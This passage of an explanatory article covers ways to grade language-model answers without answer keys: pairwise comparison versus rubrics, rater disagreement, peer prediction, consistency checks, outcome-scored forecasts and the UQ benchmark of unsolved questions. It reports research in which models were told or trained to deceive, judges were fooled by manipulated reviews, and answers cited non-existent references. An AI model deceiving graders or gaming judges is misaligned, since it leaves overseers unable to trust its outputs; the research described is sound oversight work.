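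Much of the lawyers' preference may have been for length, because the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the team rewrote the weaker answer so that the other one became the longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length. If that share applies to all the votes, removing it would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. But length may also have affected the rubric scores, and a legal memo has to be longer to cover more exceptions.

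All eight model judges that the team tested also favoured the better answer more often when they compared answers than when they used the rubrics. But GPT-5.4's ranking had a correlation with the lawyers' ranking of only 0.38 for comparisons and 0.20 for rubrics, so it was a poor substitute for the lawyers with either method.

Nagl points out that the three levels differed in every respect at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Nagl also notes that nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers. The study is therefore good evidence that comparison quickly ranks answers by overall quality, but weaker evidence that rubrics fail at their intended task. Comparison also can't set a pass mark. A model can win most of its comparisons with dangerous advice if its opponents' advice is worse, and the votes won't show why it won.

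### Keeping disagreement as data

When several people rate an answer, researchers usually take the majority's verdict as correct and count how often a model judge matches it. Suppose six out of ten experts accept an argument for recalling a product and four reject it. A judge that gives the argument a 100% chance of being acceptable gets the same full marks as one that gives it 60%, even though 60% describes the experts' views better.

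Comparing the judge's probabilities with the experts' split would fix this only if the experts' choices show what they think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that they often don't, because raters have to pick one option even when they consider several reasonable. For example, ten people might all choose "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic, but six of them might tick both "yes" and "no" if they could tick every answer they consider reasonable.

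Suppose two judges also always choose "no" when they have to pick one answer, so their forced choices are identical. When they can tick both, judge A ticks "yes" in 10% of its runs and judge B in 50%. Compared with the 60% of people who ticked "yes", A's squared error is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 and B's is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. The difference matters to a website that hides any comment that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic.

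In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, the judge that common methods ranked best did 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. A larger experiment covered eight models and 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or agrees with its source. The models differed widely in how they settled doubtful cases. When a model rated a summary's fluency negatively, the chance that it would also have ticked a positive rating ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

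Those differences could lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. For fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure based on the full spread of forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

These figures depend partly on an assumption about how people would have rated, because the existing datasets contained only their forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other answers people would have ticked, using the range they had measured in the models. Common measures led to worse choices of judge as the simulated number of double ticks rose, so the size of the problem among real raters is uncertain. To correct for it, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having them for every item. Guerdan and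 colleagues also recommend avoiding the problem where possible by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option.

A judge can reproduce the spread of expert opinion and still be wrong. If eight experts out of ten share a mistake, the best-scoring judge will make it 80% of the time. The spread can also include careless ratings, which look the same as real disagreement unless somebody asks the raters to explain their ratings or rate the item again.

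### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores an answer by how well it helps to predict what other informed people say. Two reviewers who read a paper carefully should notice some of the same flaws, so one careful review makes the other less surprising. In a version for language models, the score is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

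Suppose a paper reports a drug trial that had no control group. A language model estimates a 10% chance that another reviewer will object to this. After reading a review that raises the problem, it raises the estimate to 60%. If the other reviewer does object, the first review scores ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. In the same case, a review that only praises the writing leaves the estimate at 10% and scores 0, while one that wrongly describes a control group might lower it to 5% and score −0.69.

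Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, use this idea to grade whole reviews:

1. GPT-4o rewrites each review as a summary in a standard style, so that similar phrasing doesn't count as shared insight.
2. Llama 3.1 8B calculates how probable another person's review is, with and without the review being graded.
3. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over many papers.

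In a variant called GEM-S, the model also sees the paper's abstract in both calculations. A review then earns nothing for repeating the abstract.

GEM-S had a rank correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades on about 180 student reviews, slightly below the 0.54 of a GPT-4o judge. The judge did much worse when the team tampered with reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations. After tampering, a good grader's scores should be lower in the first two rows and no higher in the others.

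| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with one based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.07 |

The judge thus preferred reviews invented by a model that had seen only the abstract to reviews by people who had access to the whole paper. Newer judges can be fooled as well. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tested four, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, with several manipulations on several datasets. For each judge, manipulation raised scores significantly in 18 to 26 combinations of manipulation and dataset.

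A model can also estimate how much information two responses share when asked directly. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) prompted a model to say how the information in two responses was related instead of which response was better. Under attack, this method kept an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good responses from bad, while other approaches could fall to near chance.

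Peer prediction may work even when the grader is much weaker than the models it grades. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested whether grading scores could distinguish copies of a model told to answer honestly from copies told to deceive. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the graded models were more than 100 times larger than the model calculating the probabilities. A plausible reason is that a judge has to recognize a false argument, whereas peer prediction only requires a model to estimate which answers are likely to occur together.

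The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters. The questions came from benchmarks such as MMLU and MATH, so the team could check the results against known answers. But only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive, so honest answers were usually compared with other honest answers.

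That condition matters because the method rewards agreement from any shared source, including a shared mistake. If most models have learned the same false claim, an answer that repeats it predicts the others better than a correct answer does. Language models often make the same errors, so this is a serious weakness when models supply all the answers. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. Their method needs some reviews with original human content.

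Reviewers can also agree because they all took the same shortcut. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of judging a paper by how well its introduction tells a story. GEM-S handles this by giving no credit for information in the abstract. When Xu and colleagues withheld credit only for the abstract, several large models scored above the human reviewers. When they also withheld it for strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest, so the models' lead had apparently come from repeating those statements.

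Collusion is harder to prevent. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that under the original scheme, reviewers who rejected every paper would earn at least as much as honest ones. Subtracting log P(other answer) removes this reward only if the grading model already predicts that every reviewer will reject every paper. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no participant gains by being the only one to lie, but leave collusion as an open problem.

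### Consistency checks

A grader who doesn't know the correct answers may still know how the answers to several questions should fit together. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Similarly, a model that recommends a recall after three heaters overheat shouldn't advise against a recall after thirty do, all else being equal.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a product will be recalled this year and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell the model two bets that each pay $1 if they win, one on a recall for $0.70 and one against it for $0.50. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. This guaranteed profit of $0.20 shows that the two probabilities can't both be right.

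*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this into a measure of how inconsistent two forecasts are. It imagines a market that pays traders for improving a forecast, using a logarithmic score. Let a be the model's probability for the event, and b the probability implied by its answer about the negation, which is 1 minus that answer. The largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

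V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

In the recall example, a = 0.7 and b = 0.5. The trader moves both forecasts to about 60% and earns V = 0.043 whether or not the recall happens. If a and b are equal, V is 0.

The formula gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. V is about ten times as large when a is 1% and b is 5% as when a is 50% and b is 54%, although both gaps are four points. This makes sense because a 5% risk is five times a 1% risk, whereas the difference between 50% and 54% would rarely change a decision.

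A high V shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. A V of 0 shows very little, because the formula uses no information about the world. A model that always gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow in the Sahara and a 10% chance of no rain is consistent, and so is one that always answers 50% to both questions. Developers who reward consistency alone could end up with a model that is consistent but wrong. Adding more checks makes this harder, since a model that answers 50% to everything fails when it must divide 100% among three possible winners. But a model with a false belief can still pass any number of checks if it draws the right conclusions from that belief.

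### Forecasts graded by outcomes

A forecast has no answer key when the model makes it, but it gets one later. This also keeps the answer out of the model's training data. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

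This is smallest when p = q, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Xu and colleagues describe such scoring rules as the standard tool when the correct answer will eventually be known, and peer prediction as the substitute when it won't be.

Luck has a large effect on scores from a small set of forecasts. Suppose events have an 80% chance of happening, and one model always predicts 80% while another always predicts 70%. Under squared-error scoring, the better model's expected lead is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01 per question. It gains 0.05 on the other model when the event happens and loses 0.15 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation is 0.08. It therefore takes (2 × 0.08/0.01)² = 256 questions for the expected lead to equal two standard errors, and more if the outcomes are related, as with several questions about one election.

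Outcomes are less reliable for grading decisions and arguments than for grading forecasts. If a company recalls every heater, nobody finds out how many would have caught fire. Yang and colleagues chose not to grade legal briefs by who won the case, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. Outcomes can still be used to check forecasts within an argument, such as how likely another heater is to overheat within six months if the company keeps selling them.

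### Unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a benchmark from unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million questions and filtered these by age, views and votes, which left 33,916. Language models then removed questions that were unclear, too easy or impossible to judge objectively, which left 7,685. Human reviewers chose 500 of these. Most of the 500 are about science and technology, but some ask for the title of a half-remembered science fiction story.

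Experts don't have time to read every model's answer to every question, so model judges, called validators, screen the answers first. The main validator has three stages. A model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Checks are repeated at each stage, and one objection is enough to reject the answer.

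The team measured the validators' accuracy on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without showing the validators the reference answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepted.

| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, simple prompt | 58% | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages | 82% | 31% | 34% |
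| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 85% | 40% | 25% |

Even the strictest of these validators was wrong about most of the answers it accepted, and it rejected three quarters of the correct ones. It was 85% accurate, but the published rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate.

The same problem weakens one of the study's arguments. Nie and colleagues suggest that checking answers to hard questions is easier for models than producing them, because o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. No other model in that test answered better than o3, so a validator that rejected every answer would have been right at least 80% of the time. Precision and recall are better evidence than accuracy that a validator can tell right answers from wrong ones.

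Weak validators also rank models unreliably. When the team ranked the answering models with six validators of different strength, the order changed erratically, and only the strongest validator reproduced the true order. On questions with no known answers, researchers couldn't directly tell which validator had ranked the models correctly.

The best model's answers to the unsolved questions passed the validator 15% of the time. Across all models, answers to 144 questions passed. Experts, including some who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and found ten correct answers, six of them in mathematics. A common fault the validator missed was citing references that don't exist.

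Ten out of 91 is a precision of 11%, well below o3's 31% with the three-stage method on the exam questions. The drop could come entirely from a smaller share of correct answers. A validator that accepts 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones, as o3 did on the exam, has a precision of about 11% when only 4% of the answers are correct. A validator's approval is therefore least reliable on the questions that models find hardest.

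The answers came from 2025 models such as o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models would probably solve more, and a higher share of correct answers would also raise the validators' precision. When an answer passes the validators, the team posts it on a public site where experts can review it. The team ranks models only by how many of their answers people have confirmed. For some mathematical questions, a model can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, which is usually much quicker than checking the proof.
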